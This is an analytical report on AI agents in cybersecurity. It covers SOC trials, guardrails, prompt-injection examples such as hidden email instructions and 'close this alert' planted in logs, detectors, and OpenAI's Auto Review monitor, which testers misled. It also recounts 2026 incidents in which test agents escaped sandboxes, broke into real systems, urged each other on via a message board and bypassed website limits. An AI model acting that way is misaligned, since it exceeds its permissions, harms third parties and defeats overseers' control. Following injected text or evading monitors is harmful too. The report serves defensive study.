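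Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent made by the security company Dropzone AI. IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the agent and scored their investigations against experts' answers. Dropzone AI says the group without it used ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Participants with the agent finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate.

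Participants were randomly assigned, so the agent probably caused the improvement. Dropzone AI supported the project, although the Alliance says the company had no influence on the findings. Everyone worked on just two simulated cases, which is a bigger limitation. Both involved serious alerts that needed a person to confirm an attack, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The trial therefore can't show how well people with an agent would handle the harmless alerts that make up most of a real queue.

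Microsoft tested its own agent on emails that employees had reported as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as a control group that worked without its verdicts, and their own verdicts were 77% more accurate. They examined emails that the agent labelled malicious as carefully as the control group did. When the agent labelled an email harmless, they reached the same verdict much more often than the control group did.

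The paper concludes that analysts gain little from seeing the emails the agent considers harmless, so the agent might as well close them. That would save a lot of time, but it would also remove the last chance to catch an attack the agent missed. A company could keep some protection by having analysts check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

Most other studies measure less. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a ten-month study in a real SOC in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, only about seven each per month. Analysts most often asked what a command did, and only some became regular users. The study shows what they wanted from a chatbot, but it had no comparison group to show whether the chatbot made them faster or more accurate. The survey also warns that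 Microsoft was evaluating its own product in a separate trial of Security Copilot, and that participants knew whether they had the AI.

Some of the published evidence comes from very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared an agent against fixed rules on six artificial alerts. The agent caught every real threat and the rules caught 75% of them. With only six alerts, 75% must mean three out of four, so the agent caught one more threat than the rules did.

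Cisco has tried its agents on live networks at conferences. At Cisco Live in Amsterdam in February 2026, its Instant Attack Verification agent investigated 179 incidents in a week. It dismissed 176 as false alarms and passed three to analysts. Cisco says that all 176 dismissals were correct, but describes human review of only the three reports. A program that labelled every incident a false alarm would have agreed with the agent 98% of the time. Two of the three incidents involved the same attacker, who was trying to get into surveillance cameras. The report on one of them suggested data theft without evidence. Steiakogiannakis acknowledged "occasional narrative inflation" in the agent's reports.

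Oppenheimer reports in *Machine Speed, Human Judgment* that more than a dozen newcomers used agents to do the work of more experienced analysts at the Las Vegas event in June. But the newcomers also had help from people. An experienced analyst, writing for Cisco, describes having to validate all the events they sent in. Without a group of newcomers who had the same supervision and no agents, we can't tell how much the agents contributed. The SOC also saw more than 43,000 unencrypted usernames and passwords on the conference network, and in some cases software warned the owners and closed the incident without an analyst.

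Cisco's one measurement of time saved is modest. Oppenheimer reports in *From Live Event Telemetry to Action* that automation saved analysts a total of just over nine hours at the RSAC security conference in 2026. In August, Cisco set out an ambition of "100x scalability, quality, and speed" for its SOC agents.

A good trial would run in ordinary SOCs and randomly assign incidents to be handled with or without an agent. All the alerts from one intrusion would have to stay in the same group, or the agent's discoveries would help the analysts working without it. Experts would later judge the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, and would recheck a sample of the alerts each group had closed.

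Real attacks are too rare for such a trial to rely on. To show by the usual statistical standards that an agent had raised detection from 90% to 97%, researchers would need about 190 attacks in each group. If one alert in a hundred is an attack, the two groups would need about 38,000 alerts in total. The researchers could instead hire testers to stage break-ins without warning the analysts. Because the researchers would know what the testers had done, they could count the hidden accounts each group missed.

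The researchers should measure speed from the intruder's first action to the moment somebody stops it, since a fast report is of little use if nobody acts on it until morning. They should also record every wrongly locked account and disconnected server, and how long the disruption lasted. A third group should use ordinary automation, such as a fixed rule that locks the accountant's account after a login from abroad and a large transfer, because a company needs to know how much an agent adds to that.

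## What limits the damage when a defending agent is wrong?

An agent that can lock accounts to stop intruders can also lock out an accountant by mistake. A company can train the agent to make fewer mistakes and have somebody check its actions, but some mistakes will still get through. The damage they do depends on what the agent has permission to do.

### Two kinds of guardrail

Mitchell reported that Hintz wanted two kinds of guardrail. OpenAI trains one into the model, so that it tends to follow company policy and do what the user meant. The other is a set of deterministic controls, fixed technical limits such as sandboxes and network rules that don't depend on a model's judgement.

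Training helps with situations nobody planned for. If an administrator asks an agent to free up disk space, a well-trained model will probably not delete the customer records. But it may still delete them one time in a hundred, and nobody can predict when. If the agent has permission only to read the records, the computer blocks every deletion it attempts, even when the administrator does want the records gone.

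OpenAI (2026) described in May how it limits Codex on its own employees' computers. Codex can change files only in certain folders. It can contact websites on an approved list, can't contact those on a blocked list, and needs approval for any others. Its web searches return stored copies of pages. Administrators set the most important limits, and employees can't override them. Shirudo's signed shields follow the same principle, because an agent can draft a shield but can't make a machine load it.

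A simple product shows why a company needs both kinds:

expected harm per action = chance the action is wrong × chance review lets it through × damage the fixed limits still allow

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent in a security operations centre takes 2,000 actions a month, one in 200 is wrong, and review catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. On average, the agent makes ten mistakes a month and one takes effect, so the company's expected monthly loss is the average cost of one mistake. That might be $20,000 if the agent can disconnect servers, but only $200 if it can do no more than lock one account at a time.

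Halving any of the three numbers halves the expected harm, but the cheapest one to improve may not be the best choice, because the first two are averages from ordinary work. An attacker who gains influence over the agent will try to make it do the wrong thing every time, in a way that looks right to the reviewer. In the worst case, both chances rise to 100%, and each action costs $20,000 or $200, depending only on the fixed limits.

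Tight limits can also prevent an agent from stopping a real attack. An agent that can only lock accounts can't disconnect the file server while an intruder is copying its files, and at 2.30 a.m. there may be nobody awake to do it instead.

### Why a defending agent is a target

Defending agents have to read text that attackers wrote. The office router's log records whatever file names visitors type, and an agent that checks suspicious emails regularly reads messages from criminals. A language model receives this material as text, just as it receives its operator's instructions, and doesn't always distinguish the two.

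Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. An intruder might write "close this alert" in a log the agent reads. The agent's permissions make it a valuable target, because an intruder who can steer an agent that changes firewall rules doesn't need an administrator's password to change them.

Ordinary office agents face the same problem. In the interview *How Cisco Secures Personal AI Assistants for 90,000 Employees* (Bronsdon, 2026), DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software group, said email is usually the first thing people connect to a personal agent. He described an attacker hiding instructions in white text at the bottom of an email signature, where a person wouldn't notice them but an agent would read them.

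A successful injection may leave little trace in the agent's conversation with its user, who asked for legitimate work and got it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the operating system's kernel offers better evidence. The researchers ran 4,047 sessions with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own isolated container. In some sessions they tampered with the agent's tools or planted instructions in files and web pages, and in others the user's own request hid a harmful task.

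The researchers kept two records of every session. The application record contained the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the transcript. The kernel record listed what the agent's programs did on the machine, such as opening files, starting other programs and connecting to the network. The researchers then tested ten detectors on distinguishing the attacks from ordinary work, using either record or both.

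King and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so guessing would score 50%. They also tested the detectors on families of attack that were missing from their training. On these attacks, a standard statistical method called XGBoost scored 75% with the kernel record alone, its better single record, and 85% with both records. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both records, but the highest score, 92%, came from a small language model that used only the kernel record. A popular set of fixed rules for monitoring servers scored 57%.

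For types of attack the detectors had already seen, the more useful record depended on the attack. When an attack copied passwords into a log, the detectors averaged 59% with the application record and 98% with the kernel record, because the copying never appeared in the transcript. When planted text only influenced what the agent wrote, they averaged 91% with the application record and 70% with the kernel record. A company that saves only its agents' conversations would therefore miss some attacks that show up in the kernel record.

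These detectors examined finished sessions, so in this form they would alert a SOC that somebody had misused its agent but wouldn't stop the theft. The scores also don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in a company where nearly every session is harmless. A detector may need retraining when the company changes agents. One scored only 66% on sessions from a different agent, mainly because it relied on the number of temporary files. Claude's software creates these files in every session, but the other agent often created none.

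### A second agent to approve actions

OpenAI's Auto Review is meant to catch a wrong action before it happens, whether the cause is an injection or the agent's own mistake. In April, five weeks before Hintz spoke about Auto Review in Las Vegas, OpenAI published test results for it in the post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

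Tired users sometimes weaken the approval process without switching it off. A sizable minority at OpenAI had written a standing rule that approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to run. Others approved commands they didn't understand.

With Auto Review, Codex works freely inside its sandbox. Before it acts outside the sandbox, for example by contacting a new website, a reviewing agent considers the user's request, the company's security policy, the environment and the likely effects. The reviewer can approve a risky action if the user clearly requested it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, relevant results from Codex's tools and the proposed action, but not Codex's private reasoning. If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user.

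OpenAI trains the first agent to finish tasks, which can lead that agent to treat a refusal as one more obstacle. OpenAI therefore uses a separate agent, which has no task to finish, as the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

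The researchers tested the reviewer on harmful requests, many of them artificial because real ones are rare in OpenAI's traffic. It refused 90.3% of the requests in which an overeager agent would have done something like expose data or weaken security. It refused 99.3% of those that came from prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when the researchers included injections meant to delete or alter data, though they often agreed that the extra cases the reviewer let through weren't serious.

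We can use these results to estimate how many harmful actions get through. Suppose all seven refusals in the illustration were right and the reviewer catches about 90% of harmful requests, as it did in the overeagerness test. Then the 720 requests included about eight harmful ones, and the reviewer let roughly one through. At the same rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a week would have about 75 harmful ones get past review. That may be tolerable if the agents can damage only a programmer's working folder, but not if they can reach the payroll system.

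The reviewer's approval rate of about 99% offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI measured it on requests that its own employees had approved. OpenAI built Auto Review because people approve requests without thinking, so the rate shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests employees approved, but not that the employees were right. OpenAI doesn't regard Auto Review as a guarantee, and its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4, which newer models have overtaken, and stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests.

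### Agents that question each other

According to Mitchell, Grieco wants agents to check each other's conclusions as well as their actions, and considers this scepticism a security control in itself. This checking matters most when agents work in a chain. If a triage agent wrongly decides that the accountant's login was an attack, the next agent may lock the account, and a third may write a report on a break-in that never happened. An agent told to look for an innocent explanation might find the conference in the accountant's calendar.

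Agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes, which would limit how well one can check another. If two agents each miss one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only one in a hundred. If they always miss the same errors, the second agent adds expense without catching any more of them.

The CWE-bench repair results suggest that different agents' failures partly overlap. The three best agents each failed to solve between 52 and 57 of the 250 tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, all three would have failed on only about three of the same tasks, but they did so on 24. Some of those tasks may be hard for any model, and repairing code isn't the same as reviewing a decision. Still, a company that multiplies its agents' miss rates will probably greatly underestimate how often they all miss the same problem.

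Using a different model can still help, as it did on CWE-bench. According to Bronsdon, Cisco's engineers sometimes use a different model, or one from a different provider, to review code that an agent has written. Cisco is well placed to do this because it buys from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When agents got out of their test environments

Several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show what happens when guardrails are missing or fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do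 this, and they were mostly looking for answers to test questions they couldn't solve.

During the incident, OpenAI was running the models without many of the safeguards it gives customers. In later tests, the usual ChatGPT harness and instructions made a model less likely to attack the systems around it, by a factor of up to 100 or more. Auto Review wasn't running either, and when OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, and the agents had found a way out of it.

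The agents had also set up a message board where they shared discoveries. One was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took that as permission. Some agents on the board refused to take part. Evidently, agents don't become sceptical in the way Grieco recommends just by working together. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

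People also missed a chance to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a later count of four incidents, all in test environments from the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration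 error had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out.

The three models in Anthropic's first report reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then convinced itself otherwise. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading too much into these cases because they were few and involved different tasks. But they are a good example of trained behaviour failing unpredictably, since all three models had been through safety training and only one stopped.

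In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on a search task contacted a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes after July, but it found a gap in its network restrictions and paused training for the second time in three months, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted forms it shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on outside websites, some of which belonged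 to US government agencies, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Some of this happened during Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude. The company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The worst of these incidents came from tests of attacking skill with reduced safeguards, so we can't use them to estimate how often a SOC agent will misbehave. They are more relevant to agents that search for flaws, which also try attacks on running software. If the model behind one of these agents ignores its instructions, it can do serious harm unless something outside the model stops it.

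They also show that fixed limits can fail. People have to set the limits up, and may leave a connection open or overlook a flaw. The damage term in the product is what the limits actually allow, which may be much more than the operator thinks. Anthropic therefore asks organisations that test its unreleased models to check the sandbox before every evaluation, and also to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

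### What Cisco does with agents

Cisco's main way to limit the damage for its customers is to treat an agent somewhat like a new employee. Cisco says that in products it announced in March 2026, a customer registers each agent and names a person responsible for it. The agent gets permission only for a particular task and a short time, and its requests to tools pass through a gateway that can enforce the customer's rules.

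An agent investigating the accountant's login might get an hour's access to that account's records and nothing else. If it then tried to follow an injected instruction to open the payroll files, it wouldn't have permission. Naming an owner for the agent doesn't prevent damage, but the company would know whom to ask about it. Cisco's announcement includes no measurements of how well this works. It cites a survey of Cisco's large customers in which 85% were experimenting with agents and only 5% had put them into production.

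Before Cisco approves a model for its own employees, it checks how the provider stores data, who can see that data and whether the provider trains on it, Grieco said. It then assigns models to particular business functions instead of giving everyone access to all of them. These measures mostly protect Cisco's information and do less to limit the damage an agent can do.

Cisco's IT department set further conditions for MyAgent, the personal agent that the company is giving to more than 90,000 employees. Sampath told Bronsdon that Cisco had to secure every prompt going in and out, give each agent a suitable sandbox and keep employees' agents separate from one another. It also had to scan the tools that agents use and the "skills", or sets of instructions, that employees add. Employees also bring in agents from elsewhere, so Cisco blocks the agent features of products it hasn't approved.

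Cisco's newest measure is to attack AI applications before criminals do. In November it announced that AI Defense would use Claude Mythos 5 for this. A customer registers a system it has the right to test and describes its concerns in ordinary language. For example, it might be concerned that a planted instruction could make an agent that reads employees' email forward messages to a stranger. Chang and Varakantam explain that AI Defense then plans attacks, tries them and changes tactics depending on how the target responds.

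Mythos 5 is the same model that wrongly reasoned that a real target was simulated, so the limits around it matter. Customers can't give it instructions directly. Each test has a named operator and leaves an audit trail, and Cisco runs the model in a sandbox that controls what it can access and how it starts other agents, according to Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*. The feature was still "coming soon" for selected companies when Cisco announced it. Before using it, a customer should ask how Cisco enforces the registered target. Blocking every other address at the network level would prevent the model from attacking the wrong company by mistake, whereas naming the target only in the model's instructions relies on the model following them.

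## Do agents help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers can use agents too, and they have less need for guardrails because they lose little if an agent crashes someone else's server. But defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone else sees it, and since April 2026 some of them have had stronger models than the public. How much these advantages help depends on how long they last and how quickly fixes reach the machines at risk.

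### What defenders have that attackers don't

The office router's manufacturer has the source code of the log page, knows what the page is supposed to do and can have an agent check it for flaws before selling any routers. An attacker usually starts later, with only the finished product. If the manufacturer removes the flaw before release, no customer has to install a patch for it.

AI searches of Firefox, a browser people already use, have helped Mozilla find and fix many vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after getting access to the stronger Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous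 14 months.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Cisco, by May. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has several tiers. The highest, Daybreak Red, is for approved defenders who research vulnerabilities and test exploits (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). An approved engineer with this access, or with GPT-5.5-Cyber, can ask for a working exploit to confirm a flaw. The provider may block the same request from anyone else.

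Daubois works on the security of PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain it. The project got access to Mythos mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software. OpenAI also offered the project Daybreak Red as part of its support for open-source maintainers. PHP is an obvious candidate for such programmes because so much depends on it. But someone who maintains a small library alone may know nobody at Alpha-Omega, even if thousands of programs use the library.

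A school district is unlikely to get this kind of access. It benefits indirectly when Cisco uses Mythos to fix the software in the district's switches, but only if somebody installs the fix. Restricting a model for longer gives the chosen companies more time but also keeps the model from smaller defenders. On the Mayer Brown podcast, Eric Wenger, Cisco's senior director for technology policy, discussed a related tension between giving defenders early access and getting new technology to market quickly.

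Control over access also lets providers ban users, as Hintz described in June. A provider can close the account of someone who asks its model to break into a hospital, but the attacker may then open another account under a false name or switch to a downloaded model, which nobody can take away. Bans therefore help most when downloadable models are much weaker than those that require an account.

### Why one flaw can be enough

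A defender has to find all the serious flaws in a product, while an attacker needs only one. If a product has 100 vulnerabilities and an attacker's agent has a one in ten chance of finding each, the agent will almost certainly find at least one. If the manufacturer has removed 95 of them, the chance falls to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But if ten attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is back above 99%.

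Real searches aren't independent, which helps the manufacturer. Attackers whose models resemble its own will mostly find flaws it has already fixed. Attackers with a different model may do better, because different models catch different bugs, as Cloudflare found. The manufacturer therefore has a good reason to search with several models, including the ones attackers can download.

Patches also help attackers. It used to take scarce specialists to work out what a patch had changed from the finished program alone, but models can now do much of that work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them on its own. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't available. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Keeping source code private therefore protects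 software less than it used to.

An attacker doesn't need a restricted model for this. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Mozilla hadn't yet shipped them, so users couldn't install them. Mozilla's many fixes made Firefox safer, but each one it published also gave anyone reading the code a hint about the flaw.

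GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

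The previous version, GLM-5.2, hardly needed such changes. It refused none of the offensive security tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that criminal hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help them.

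As a precaution, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and delayed the download by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is less than half of Verizon's 43-day median for fixing one.

### How long the head start lasts

AISI measured the lag by finding older closed models that did about as well as new open-weight ones. On tests of separate skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test is more useful for comparing models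 than for predicting how they would do against a real company.

On 16 October Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, this time for GLM-5.3. It used a different measure from AISI's, so the two estimates don't show whether the lag has grown since the summer.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in skill that AISI had seen. If open-weight models took six to seven months to catch up with them, attackers would have had something comparable by October or November. This estimate is rough, because a lag measured on earlier models may not hold after such a large jump. AISI warned against using its result as a forecast.

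The gap also varies by task. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, beating two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on a test of writing exploits. An average head start of half a year can therefore be much shorter for one part of an attack.

Six or seven months is still four to five times Verizon's median. But that median understates the wait, and defenders must first find the flaws and write the patches. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* argues that the release of a smaller GLM-5.3 means Glasswing and Daybreak are running out of time, and that the hard part left is getting fixes onto people's machines.

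Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further in its title, but "moot" is too strong, given how many bugs Mozilla fixed in one month with early access. The head start helps a lot with software that updates itself, but very little with a router that somebody patches once a year.

The lag also limits what a ban can achieve. A banned attacker who switches to the best downloadable model loses about half a year of progress. That may prevent an attack that needs the newest model, but it won't stop one that a model from six months earlier could carry out.

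### PHP2Shell, from first signs to attacks

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, tested these arguments. The flaws were in PHP itself, so an attacker could break into a site even if its programmers had made no mistakes.

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. In the first flaw, if a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier visitor's request, and a later request could then use it. With either flaw, under the right conditions, an attacker could run commands on the server without logging in. On one common setup, an attack using the first flaw worked with default settings before any of the website's own code ran.

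According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing an issue from an outside audit. Nobody had a working attack. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes in many third-party extensions. The work kept stalling because the team decided by consensus and was short of people, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

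Calif, the firm that later disclosed Java4Shell, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-backed programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz followed with further methods of attack on 24 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did.

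That leaves out the developer who came across the problem in 2024. The AI-assisted researchers added proof that an attacker could use it, which made the repair the team's top priority. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, similarly describes bugs that seemed impossible to exploit in 2024 but became working exploits with some help from AI. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits the August reports with showing how serious the problem was.

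Calif took 12 days to show the danger. The repair took another 71 days, and people eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. AI helped the PHP team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person worked on every patch.

The team planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but moved the date up by a day after the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the security effort in September, submitted the changes at 6.30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reported that the fixes came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak.

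Operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took websites offline that day. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *PHP2Shell* that this was a precaution, so the outages don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first apparent exploit request reached them about 16 hours before the fix and seven hours after the leak. By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

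Few of these requests seem to have worked. Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys that ran an unpatched version. Karimi had deliberately made those decoys easy to attack by having a single PHP process handle every request. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in.

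Soon afterwards, security firm Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. According to a passage quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), the attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the operating system's kernel. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, put the number at 24 firewalls and reported that the attack hit targets in four countries.

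Tsai also quotes one explanation for the small number of victims, which is that the attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on the server, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. This may not protect sites for long. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had a private exploit that worked under load on standard setups with several processes.

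The fix for PHP2Shell was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched the gap it had left, along with six other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later another flaw reopened the same path of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). As with plexus-utils, people had written or reviewed the incomplete patch.

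### Did the attacks come before the disclosure?

One of Thomas Graf's reasons for using Shirudo was that attackers increasingly exploit flaws before anyone discloses them. How often this happens depends on which flaws we count. If researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 20 of them, 12 before disclosure, then attackers exploited 60% of those 20 flaws before disclosure, but only 1.2% of all 1,000. A company that mistakes the first percentage for the second will think that patching is nearly pointless.

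The first percentage is also biased, because people sometimes learn of a flaw only by catching someone using it, and in those cases the attack always comes first. If defenders' agents find thousands of flaws that no attacker ever uses, the second percentage will fall even if attackers are as active as before.

In the original records for PHP2Shell, the date of the first known exploitation depends on whether attempts count or only confirmed successes. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix, and Arghire (2026) based the headline *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* on it. But in the statement Tsai quotes, Amazon said it was unclear whether this or the other early attempts would have worked on real systems. The first known evidence of a successful attack, from Karimi, is dated 24 October, three days after the fix, though earlier victims may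 not have noticed.

PHP2Shell therefore supports the claim that somebody outside the group of researchers knew about the flaw before the public did, but one case can't show how common this is. To test Graf's claim, we would need the date of the first attack on every exploited flaw from several years, using the same definition of an attack throughout. We would also need to separate out the flaws that became public because of an attack.

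### What each side gained

Defenders had 67 days between Calif's report and the first known attempt. They lost a day to the leak, because a fix was nearly ready when the news got out. If the news had come out on 12 August, websites might have had to either stay offline for weeks or run software that strangers could take over. This is the best evidence for giving defenders strong models early.

The case also shows how easily that advantage can be lost. Somebody tried an attack while the details were still supposed to be secret. By then, dozens of people must have known about the flaw, across PHP's team, three groups of researchers and the people preparing the release. Finding more flaws means keeping more such secrets at once.

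Cisco had expected strong models to lower the skill attackers need. PHP2Shell only partly supports this. Requests came from hundreds of addresses, but after nearly a week the security writer Sanabria judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked. The flaw remained hard to exploit even with many people and models trying. The campaign Dream found suggests that a capable group can get further with AI's help than the crowd can.

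Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether October was a real emergency or an overreaction. The low number of known victims doesn't settle the question, since it is probably due partly to organisations quickly patching or disconnecting many servers and partly to the exploit being unreliable on the rest. Anyone deciding whether to go offline on 21 October knew that researchers had a working attack but couldn't know how many criminals had one too.

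### A security expert for everyone by 2029?

According to BizTech, Hintz promised that within three years everyone would have machine experts that would "do all the security for them". These are separate forecasts about who will have the tool and how much work will be left for people.

The first is quite plausible, since models are getting cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. A school district could use a similar agent to test its own network. Open-weight models help here too, because the district wouldn't need anyone's approval and could keep its data on its own machines. Downloading one can be the quickest way for a small organisation to get a capable agent, though criminals can download the same models.

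The second forecast is much harder to believe. Suppose the agent reports that the district's library catalogue runs on a version of PHP with a critical flaw. Somebody has to check whether the catalogue will work with a newer version, schedule downtime and call the supplier when it breaks. The agent may eventually do some of this, but it can't decide what the district can do without or make an unresponsive supplier release an update.

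The smallest website owners had the easiest time with PHP2Shell, as long as someone else ran their servers. Stewart (2026) reports in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that WordPress.com protected the sites it hosts on the day of the release, and their owners didn't have to do anything. If Hintz's forecast comes true, most small organisations may be protected in the same way, by agents and supervising engineers working for their hosting company, but a district that runs its own old server would not be.

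Many servers are in that position. The flaws went back to PHP 5.4, but the new releases covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq also lists fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but only as source code, which someone has to turn into a working program. A site running a version older than 7.4 has to upgrade, and its own code may need changes first.

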